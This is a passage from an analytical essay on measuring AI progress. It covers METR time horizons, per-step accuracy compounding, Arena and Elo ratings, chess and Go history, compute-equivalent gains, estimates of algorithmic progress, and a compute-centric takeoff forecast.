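| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

GPT-5.6 Sol is slightly behind Claude Opus 4.6 under the first rule, but its horizon is more than 20 times as long under the last. The scoring rule alone accounts for the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours, which is about 4.6 doublings, or 20 months of progress at the recent pace. METR doesn't consider any of the three values robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond the best existing systems.

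### How small gains in accuracy become large gains in length

Suppose a task has n steps, a model completes each step with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the whole task. The model's chance of finishing is p^n. It therefore succeeds half the time at this length:

- 50% length = ln 0.5 / ln p

| Accuracy per step | 50% length | 80% length |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 69 steps | 22 steps |
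| 99.9% | 693 steps | 223 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 2,231 steps |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it makes the task length at which a model succeeds half the time ten times longer. Accurate charts of the same progress can therefore look very different, with accuracy leveling off near 100% while task length rises steeply.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. For the 50% length to keep doubling from one step, per-step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84%, 92% and then 96%. The gains in accuracy shrink even though the length grows exponentially.

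They then tested how long models could carry out a very simple plan. Each model received a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. At every turn it got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first.

All but the two smallest of the seven models were almost perfect on the first turn. Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes led to more mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted more errors into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later.

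Models trained to reason before answering didn't have this problem. When the test put many steps in one turn, GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet, in second place, managed 432. So the experiment supports the claim that models with similar scores on a short test can differ greatly on a long one, but not the assumption of a constant error rate.

METR's results don't fit that assumption well either. Under the formula, the 80% length is about a third of the 50% length, but Kwa and colleagues found that it was between a sixth and a quarter. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. If its failures were random slips, it would have had mixed results on most of these tasks. Compounding probably explains part of the growth in time horizons, but the range of tasks that a model can do at all must also have grown.

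### From index points to minutes

The ECI and METR's horizons can be converted into each other, at least roughly. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates, C, with the logarithms of METR's horizons. They fitted a straight line to about 60% of the models and used the rest to check it. The line had an R² of 0.85, and it corresponds to:

- time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

With the horizon in minutes, this conversion gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4, which had a capability of 1.60, and three hours for GPT-5, which had a capability of 2.65. When capability increases linearly, the horizon grows exponentially.

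| Capability C | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon in minutes | 4 | 11 | 34 | 104 | 315 |

Each step adds 0.3 units of capability and roughly triples the horizon. The first step lengthens the horizon by about 8 minutes and the last by about 210. At the frontier's rate of 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

If every model lay exactly on this curve, a jump would be the same number of years on both measures, provided that researchers fitted a straight line to C and an exponential to the horizon. But the fit leaves 15% of the variation in the log of the horizon unexplained, so a model can be ahead of the trend on one measure and on trend on the other. Both measures also rise over time, which would produce a strong correlation even if they tracked somewhat different abilities. Still, the combined index predicted horizons better than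 most single benchmarks did, as the median R² among the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

### Exponential, faster or leveling off

On the logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line, faster-than-exponential growth bends upward, and a slowdown bends downward. METR fits a straight line. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a reanalysis posted online, tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time and found that all four fitted the results about equally well but gave different forecasts.

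| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential horizon) | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Leveling off | Almost never | Almost never |

The size of a jump also depends on which trend it is measured against. A model that reached a one-month horizon in June 2026 would be 27 months ahead of the straight line but only 17 months ahead of the quadratic curve.

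A METR researcher replied that METR also had results for models going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a straight line or a slightly faster power law would fit the whole history best. When the reanalysis was repeated with the older models included, the four shapes still fitted about equally well, although none fitted a visible bend in the trend around 2024 well. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's estimate for the same period, so the disagreement is mainly about extrapolation.

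Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) that growth might already be slowing. They fitted an S-curve directly to the horizons of 15 frontier models up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. The curve's inflection point, after which growth slows, fell on June 6, 2025. By their measure, the S-curve's average squared error was less than a tenth that of METR's exponential.

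That comparison favors the S-curve because it measures errors in minutes rather than on a logarithmic scale. Predicting 8 minutes for a model with a 4-minute horizon counts the same as predicting 114 minutes for a model with a 110-minute horizon. The latest models therefore dominate the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the first error is a doubling and the second is negligible. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two curves were fitted by different criteria and aren't directly comparable.

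Later results also contradict this particular curve. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons in mid-2025 were around two hours, so an inflection point then implies a ceiling of roughly four hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was well above that in early 2026, even with the public tasks excluded.

The broader argument has not been refuted. Ge and colleagues suggest that progress came from two overlapping S-curves, first from larger models and then from training models to reason, and that it would slow without another breakthrough. They estimated that the reasoning curve would reach its inflection point in June 2026, and METR has no reliable measurements late enough to test this.

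METR replies that it has seen no evidence of a slowdown, and that the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good objection to forecasting a ceiling, but it also means that early data can't rule one out. METR (2026) also finds it plausible that growth will eventually become faster than exponential, because AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, but says there is little data on how quickly this would happen.

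### Different horizons in different fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Many of these benchmarks had no measured human times or no results for individual tasks, so the estimates are rough.

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, science questions and contest mathematics | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
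| Operating a computer visually | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings shorter, which is a lag of nearly two years if the horizon doubles every four months. METR likewise puts computer use about two years behind the other intellectual tasks. The lag is easier to interpret than the ratio because it doesn't require us to decide how much capability a doubling represents.

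There is no obvious way to combine horizons from different fields into one general horizon. If a model has a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and 2 minutes in computer use, the average of the two is 51 minutes and the geometric mean is about 14. Neither is the length of task that the model can do in general. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude.

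In some fields, task length is a poor guide to difficulty. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 minutes to an hour. Extending that trend would put its horizon at more than 1,000 minutes of video, but this figure is not very informative because a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments. Similarly, Epoch AI notes that AI systems can quickly find facts in texts that would take most people days to read. METR leaves out benchmarks where success depends too weakly on task length, and suggests that the ordinary percentage score may be more informative for them.

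### Why METR trusts the trend more than the values

METR's main defense is that its doubling time is much more reliable than any one model's horizon. If every task takes half as long as METR estimates, every horizon is twice as long as it should be, but neither the doubling time nor a jump measured in years changes. Errors also tend to affect all models in the same direction, since a set of tasks that happens to be easy raises all their scores.

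This defense works for errors that are the same at every length. It is weaker for the newest models, whose horizons depend on the longest tasks. A statistician who works with METR said that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had measured human times and the rest had only estimates. If those estimates are too high, the latest models will seem to have advanced faster than they did. METR acknowledges that such an error could distort its measurement of how much progress accelerated in 2025.

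METR also thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model's time horizon is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Even a 20% lead equals only about a month of progress at the recent pace, and it is far smaller than the uncertainty in either model's horizon.

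## Ratings from head-to-head comparisons

Contests are less likely than benchmarks or timed tasks to become too easy, because the opponents improve too. The physicist Arpad Elo devised Elo ratings for chess players, and researchers also use them for game-playing programs and chatbots.

### What a rating point means

The difference d between two players' ratings predicts the stronger player's average score, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as a half:

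- expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so the expected score is 1/1.56, or 64%. For a lead of 400 points, it is 1/1.1, or 91%. The ECI uses the same logistic curve, with a benchmark in place of the opponent.

| Lead in points | Expected score | Odds of winning, ignoring draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
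| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Chatbot leaderboards use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which is closely related to Elo. It gives each player a strength p, and A beats B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). This is equivalent to the Elo formula on a scale where multiplying a player's strength by ten adds 400 points to its rating. Chess organizations update ratings after new games because players' skill changes. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model instead means finding the strengths that best explain all the results at once, which suits AI models that don't change after release.

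The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena (Chiang et al., 2024), now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By November 2026, Arena had 9.2 million votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026).

Each extra 100 points of rating multiplies the odds of winning by 1.78, anywhere on the scale. Anyone can check this, because if A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should score 76% against C. If such predictions hold, ratings are an interval scale for winning against the opponents in the pool.

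Ratings from head-to-head comparisons are not an interval scale for general ability. Suppose a new model gives the better answer to 80% of hard prompts, and voters split evenly on easy prompts because they see no difference. If all the prompts are hard, the new model leads by 241 points. If half are easy, it leads by 108, and if four-fifths are easy, by 42. The improvement is the same in each case. As models get better, more everyday prompts become easy for all of them, so later advances may look smaller than earlier ones.

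### Opponents, voters and lopsided results

According to *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023), a rating describes relative skill within a given pool of players. Adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction, so ratings can drift even if nobody's ability changes. In June 2025, Google announced that a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had gained 24 points and reached 1,470. In October, Gemini 2.5 Pro was still first in LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview*, but its rating was 1,451. LMArena had changed how it weights votes in the meantime, which may explain some of the drop. Comparing ratings within one edition of a leaderboard is safer than comparing them across editions.

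Voters' standards can change too. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 comparing fixed versions of models. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. The same voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first vote. In 2024, however, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner didn't change.

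This is reassuring about the order of the models, but harsher voters could still shrink the gaps between them. Suppose a leaderboard counts "both are bad" as a draw, and the stronger of two models wins two-thirds of the decisive votes. If decisive votes fall from 70% to 56% of all votes, roughly the decline that Chen and colleagues found in 2024, the stronger model's lead falls from 83 points to 66. In May 2026, Arena began including votes from a format that allows no draws, which would widen the gaps.

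It is hard to measure the size of a gap from very one-sided contests. A player who is 800 points ahead wins 99% of games, and one who is 1,200 points ahead wins 99.9%. Over 100 games, the difference is about one loss. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) notes that a player who never loses has no finite rating, because the logarithm of the odds becomes infinite. Measuring a large gap therefore requires a chain of opponents of intermediate strength, much as overlapping models connect an easy benchmark to a hard one.

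### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

In rock-paper-scissors, each move beats one of the others and loses to the third. If the moves were players who met equally often, Elo would give all three the same rating and predict even odds for games whose results are certain.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi et al., 2018) shows when Elo ratings can reproduce the true chances of winning. For any three players, the odds of A beating B, multiplied by the odds of B beating C, must equal the odds of A beating C. This rule fails when there are cycles, such as when A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. It can also fail without cycles, if A beats C more or less often than the other two results imply, and then the ratings may still rank the players correctly but get the gaps between them wrong.

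Cycles also make ratings depend on which opponents are in the pool. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 76% of the time. All three get the same rating. If an exact copy of C joins the pool and every pair plays equally often, B has two opponents it usually beats, while A has two it usually loses to. B's rating ends up about 90 points above A's, although A still beats B 76% of the time.

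Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a multidimensional Elo, which gives each player extra numbers to describe cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. It can predict results better than ordinary Elo, but a single number no longer captures a player's strength, so there may be no single measure of how far ahead a new player has jumped.

### What voters reward

People may vote for an answer because it is longer or better formatted. LMSYS (2024), which ran Arena at the time, introduced a version of the ranking that adjusts for length, headings, bold text and lists. On hard prompts, this moved Claude 3.5 Sonnet into a tie for first place and Llama 3.1 405B up to third. The adjustment can't remove the effect of a flattering tone, and it may penalize an answer that is longer because it contains more useful information.

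Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes two further biases in the format without draws. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier answers in the conversation. Arena now estimates both effects and removes them from the ratings.

A company can also gain points by entering many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) criticized Arena for letting some developers test several variants privately and publish only the best score. Suppose a developer enters ten equally good variants, and chance typically moves each measured rating by about 10 points. The highest-rated one will look about 15 points stronger than it is.

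In a post that predates the paper, the operator presented more than 300 pre-release evaluations as a benefit because they gave its community access to unreleased models (LMArena, 2025). In September 2025 it began marking the score of an anonymously tested model as "preliminary" until the model collected enough new votes after release. New votes should remove most of the luck from a selected score, but the developer still benefits from having learned which of ten variants voters like best. The final rating can therefore be accurate and still overstate how much the developer's models have improved.

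### Chess

Game ratings don't depend on judges' taste, because the rules decide who wins, and they have a longer history. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard computers. The best program's rating rose steadily, and its largest jump, in 2008, equaled four years of progress.

Even that jump was only partly due to a new program, Deep Rybka 3, which took the lead just as the association moved some programs to a computer with twice the clock speed and eight times the memory. The average program on the list gained 120 points. Rating lists that kept their old hardware also jumped at about that time, but by roughly 120 points less.

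The list covers only ordinary computers, so it excludes Deep Blue, the special-purpose IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A record of the best chess-playing system regardless of cost might look less smooth.

### Go and the hardware behind AlphaGo

Go is the stronger candidate for a jump. In October 2015, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui in all five formal games, and the president of the British Go Association called it a "large, sudden jump in strength". Five wins are weak evidence of the jump's size, since a player rated only 200 points higher than an opponent would win all five games a quarter of the time. Fan also won two of the five informal games.

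AlphaGo had a large lead over other Go programs in DeepMind's own tests, but Brundage, in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016), argued that much of that lead came from computing power. The version in DeepMind's main comparison ran on 48 CPUs and 8 GPUs. With only one GPU, it would have been slightly ahead of the older programs Crazy Stone and Zen, which used somewhat fewer CPUs and, in Crazy Stone's case, no GPUs. The largest version used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. AlphaGo's estimated rating rose from about 2,200 for the smallest version to well over 3,000 for the largest, which is the difference between an amateur and a professional.

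Rival programs were also improving quickly. Facebook's had gained two or three ranks in a few months, also with the help of neural networks. A forecast based on the trend up to 2011 had predicted superhuman Go in four years, and Brundage considered that forecast wrong by only a year. He concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that it wasn't clear whether it was still ahead once the trend was adjusted for hardware, data and effort.

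Whether to adjust for hardware depends on the question. To find out whether Go-playing methods suddenly improved, we should compare programs on equal hardware, and the case for a jump is then weak. To find out how suddenly a new ability can appear in the world, we should compare the best systems at any cost, because a company that suddenly spends far more on computing can build a much stronger player. The case for a jump is stronger on that measure, though a few years' lead would still be small beside the jumps in explosives or ship size. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends* quotes AI Impacts' list of research projects, where the hardware-adjusted version is called "particularly important" to check, but the paper's 38 trends don't include Go.

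Progress remained fast after AlphaGo. In May 2017, a later version beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. By October, DeepMind had AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves rather than expert games, according to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017). It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke, a lead of about 360 rating points. The change is less abrupt over a longer period. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that programs took more than thirty years to go from human beginner level to beyond the best professionals.

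### Chatbot ratings in late 2026

Chatbot ratings show jumps that the ECI does not. When Gemini 2.5 Pro came out in March 2025, it led Arena by more than 40 points. Interconnects' *Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's second chance with AI* called this the second-largest jump by a new leader, after GPT-4 Turbo's. On the ECI, it scored only two points above o1, which had been released three and a half months earlier. The index usually rises 14 points a year, so the expected gain over that period was four points.

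An online analysis, *what is lmarena actually measuring*, put Gemini 2.5 Pro's rating 71 points above what its release date would predict. The analysis suggests that the model may have been more persuasive rather than more often correct, or that changes in Arena's methods raised its rating. Either explanation would fit the model's modest gain on the ECI.

In 2026, Arena's frontier was nearly flat for months and then rose. The table shows each model that set a new record, based on ratings from November 22.

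| Model | Joined Arena's text leaderboard | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 1,503 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 1,504 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 25, 2026 | 1,507 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September 30, 2026 | 1,520 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | By November 22, 2026 | 1,527 |

The first three records differ by only four points, a pace of about 6 points a year. At that pace, Gemini 4 Argon's 13-point gain would be a jump of two years, but this figure depends on a short, flat trend made of differences too small to trust. Voters would be expected to prefer even Gemini 4 Carbon to the February model only 53% of the time. The top rating rose from 1,451 in October 2025 to 1,527 in November 2026, or roughly 70 points a year if the two editions are comparable. At that pace, a 13-point gain takes about two months.

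The top ECI score kept rising during those months, in line with the usual 14 points a year. In Epoch AI's *Models*, it went from 159, for a model released in March, to 166, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September. GPT-6 Astra leads that list but isn't among the top 15 on Arena, where GPT-5 also ranks below the older GPT-4.5.

Arena presents its text ranking as a guide to the best model for "everyday chat", while the ECI contains many difficult tests of mathematics, science and programming, so the two can reasonably rank models differently. Arena's ratings also vary with the kind of prompt. Gemini 4 Carbon leads second place by seven points overall, but by one point on software prompts.

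## Training compute as a unit of capability

Brundage asked how much of AlphaGo's lead came from computing power. Conversely, researchers can ask how much extra computing would have produced the same gain as any given improvement. The answer is a multiple, such as 5 or 20, and it gives a common unit for gains on very different tests.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count these as floating-point operations, or FLOP. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by common estimates.

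### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare techniques that improve a model after its main training, such as teaching it to use a web browser. Because these techniques help on different tests, whose points aren't comparable, they converted each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain:

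1. Measure the score of a model trained with an amount of compute F, without the technique.
2. Measure the score of a model trained with the same compute, with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute F′ that a model without the technique would need to match the higher score.
4. Divide F′ by F.

In one example, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a specially trained copy of the model picked the most promising one. Together they outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was equivalent to multiplying training compute by more than 26.

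Effective compute is the actual training compute multiplied by the gain from better methods. If today's methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a run of 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 10²⁶ operations by 2020 standards. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates the growth of effective compute by multiplying three yearly factors: 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms. The product is about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10.

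### From index points to compute

Ho and colleagues used the capability estimates behind the ECI to work out how quickly methods improve. They assumed this relationship:

- C = k × ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, estimated from its benchmark scores, and F is its training compute. The slope k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data.

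To estimate k, they compared larger and smaller models that Meta had trained in the same way. Three families of Llama models gave an average of 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. They then calculated b for each frontier model and found that it rose by 0.297 a year. Better methods therefore reduced the compute needed for a given capability by this factor each year:

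- yearly reduction = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year, which would add 0.27 units a year. Adding 0.297 for better methods gives 0.57, close to the 0.55 units a year that frontier models gained.

But the sixfold figure depends heavily on k.

| Model family | k | Yearly gain in b | Yearly reduction in compute | 95% interval |
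|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

A low k raises the estimate because less of the progress is attributed to growth in compute and more to better methods, and because each unit of b converts into a larger multiple of compute. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it, so their full range runs from 1 to 50.

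Other analyses of the same data gave different answers. Estimating k from all models at once, instead of within families, gave a reduction by a factor of about three a year. That probably understates progress, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods, so the estimate attributes some of the methods' effect to compute. A regression on compute and release date gave a factor of 20. Tracking the models that used the least compute within narrow bands of capability gave factors from 2 to 400.

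Estimating annual progress from a short interval can produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that monthly rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

### A jump in compute and in years

If a new model scores 0.3 units above the trend, a developer using the old methods would need e^(0.3/k) times as much compute to match its score.

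| k | Equivalent increase in compute | Years of overall progress | Years of compute growth alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 4.5 times | 0.55 | 0.9 |
| 0.168 | 6 times | 0.55 | 1.1 |
| 0.12 | 12 times | 0.55 | 1.6 |

The increase in compute depends on k, but the years of overall progress don't. The formula makes effective compute proportional to e^(C/k), so k cancels out when we fit an exponential trend to effective compute and convert the increase to years. Uncertainty about k does affect the last column, because that column uses the growth rate of actual training compute, which is five times a year whatever k is.

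The uncertainty also grows with the size of the advance. GPT-5 was 1.05 units above GPT-4, which is equivalent to about 500 times as much compute if k is 0.168. The multiple is about 190 with the Llama 2 slope and about 6,300 with the Llama 3.1 slope.

### How far compute is a natural unit

Training compute is the number of operations used to train a model. These operations are physical events that anyone with access to the computers could count, so training compute is a ratio scale. But it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. GPT-5's training may have been equivalent to using 500 times GPT-4's compute, but few people would call the model 500 times as capable.

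The compute equivalent of an AI technique can change with the test, the size of the model and the older method chosen for comparison. By contrast, an explosive's TNT equivalent means much the same for a small charge as for a large one, because twice as much TNT releases twice the energy.

The estimated gain from a technique can depend heavily on the test, as it did for Google's Minerva. Its developers trained the language model PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers and had it generate many answers and submit the most common one. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this was equivalent to 12 times the training compute on science and mathematics questions from a broad knowledge test, but 1.2 million times on a harder mathematics test. They considered some of their Minerva estimates implausibly high and attributed this to the relationship they had assumed between scores and compute.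 A multiple can also be huge when a technique improves scores only modestly, if extra training does little to improve scores on that test.

Training compute doesn't work as a unit if the old method could never reach the new score, because F′ is then infinite, just as the first scooter was infinitely far above a trend of zero. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model run code, store memories and browse the web. No amount of training would let a model do these things without the software.

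A milder form of this problem affects ordinary benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had in 2012. A harder target would have made better methods look more important, because early models might have needed arbitrarily large amounts of compute to reach it.

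Using more compute for each answer can also replace training. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote many candidate programs for each problem and then selected a few to submit. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates outperformed a version with 9 billion parameters that wrote a thousand, although the larger one took about 100 times as much compute to train. A trained model's effective compute can therefore vary widely with how much compute its user uses for each answer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to using about ten times as much training compute, at a substantially higher cost per answer.

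Running an AI system with more compute doesn't always make up for lower ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* criticizes models of AI research in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Such models imply that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

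### When a new method changes the slope

The formula C = k × ln F + b assumes that better methods raise b and leave k unchanged, so an improvement is equivalent to multiplying compute by the same factor at every scale. A new method that changes k has no single compute-equivalent gain.

Suppose an old method and a new one both score 0 with 10²⁰ operations, and each tenfold increase in compute adds 1 point with the old method and 2 points with the new one. With 10²² operations, the old method scores 2 and the new one scores 4. The old method would need 10²⁴ operations to score 4, which is 100 times as many. The new method needs only 10²¹ to score 2, which is a tenth as many. The improvement is therefore equivalent to either a 100-fold or a 10-fold increase in compute, and both are reasonable measures. They would agree if a tenfold increase in compute added the same number of points with each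 method.

Gundlach and colleagues found a real case of this by training small language models of two designs. The LSTM was the leading design before 2017, and nearly all large language models since then have used the Transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy at predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

Extrapolated to the scale of 2023, the switch between the two designs was worth an estimated 352 times as much compute, and all the improvements since 2012 together were worth 3,360 times. At the smallest scales, the total was under 100 times. Developers with large computing budgets therefore gained much more from the same ideas than developers with small ones.

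The choice of baseline can affect whether we measure any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of modern Transformers trained with more compute each year. The Transformers' efficiency grew by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but showed no growth relative to a simpler Transformer, because they were always about twice as efficient as it was.

These results are uncertain for two reasons. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, so the figures for 2023 are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) also found no statistically significant change after late 2022 in the effect of compute on scores in MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test. However, its estimates all leaned toward a steeper slope in later periods, and no design change in the period it studied was as large as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.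 The slope may have changed in 2017 and been fairly stable since.

### Why estimates of progress disagree

Nobody observes the quality of methods directly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares algorithmic progress to productivity in economics, which is the growth left after accounting for labor and capital. Any error in measuring compute or capability therefore ends up in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

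Early estimates were that better methods multiplied effective compute by between two and three each year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found a doubling time of about 9 months, and *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found one of 8.4 months. Much higher estimates came later from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, and from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

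| Source | What the estimate covers | Yearly reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Main training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7 times (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected improvements, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1 times |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models on many benchmarks | 6 times (1 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 to 60 times |
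| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training | 10 times (2 to 50) |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI estimated how quickly the compute needed to match a level that some model had already reached fell, and it included improvements made after the main training run. Catching up may be easier than advancing the frontier, because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of BERT's training compute.

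Epoch AI also thinks much of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data, which may help explain why their estimate is low.

The 2024 estimate also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could have seriously biased the result, and Epoch AI accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so researchers have few models to work with.

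Some quite different approaches give similar estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about four times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and an estimate of about three times a year based on falling prices. Progress of several times a year is therefore plausible, but no particular figure is well established.

The uncertainty matters for forecasts of whether AI could speed up its own development without more computers or human researchers. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, self-sustaining acceleration occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

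### Compute as the axis of a takeoff model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, uses effective compute as the capability scale in a forecasting model. He wanted to know how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them.

His best guess was that training AI that can perform 100% of tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute (four orders of magnitude) as training AI that can perform 20%, though anything from one to eight orders of magnitude seemed plausible. He interpolated between these two endpoints for AI that can perform a share of tasks in between.

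The speed comes from growth in spending, hardware and software. In a simple version without help from AI, effective compute grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, so crossing the gap takes eight years. In the full model, AI speeds up research and economic growth as it automates more tasks, and the median time to cross it across the simulations is about three years.

Progress can be sudden in this model even if effective compute grows smoothly. If it grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a gap of one order of magnitude would take two years to cross and a gap of eight would take sixteen. The width of the gap depends on how much capability each extra order of magnitude adds, which we can't learn by counting operations.

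The model also assumes that enough compute could have produced AGI with 2020 methods and that better software only reduces the amount required, so it excludes abilities that those methods could never reach. Davidson acknowledged that it omits some kinds of discontinuous progress and delays in deploying AI, and he adjusted his own forecast by eye. His median stayed at three years, but his 10th percentile fell from 0.8 years to 0.3 and his 90th rose from 12.5 years to 20.

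## Economic value and replaced labor as units

Davidson's model weights tasks by their economic value. Money is an attractive unit for AI capability because it puts a legal contract, a floor plan and a computer program on one scale with a true zero. But "the economic value of AI" can mean at least four quantities:

- revenue, which is what customers pay AI companies
- the value of the work AI could do, at the wages people now earn for it
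- the share of tasks or jobs AI could take over from people
- the effect of AI on total output, meaning everything an economy produces

Suppose a country's translators do $1 billion of work a year, and a new AI system could do 60% of it, worth $600 million, equally well. If customers have so far switched only a third of that work to AI, at a twentieth of the old price, the AI company's revenue is $10 million. Economic output rises by nearly $200 million if the displaced translators find equally productive jobs, but by almost nothing if they find no work, because the economy then gets only the same translations as before.

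A price war could halve the company's revenue to $5 million without changing what the system can do.

### Benchmarks built from paid work

Three benchmarks use jobs that people were paid to do, or that resemble them closely.

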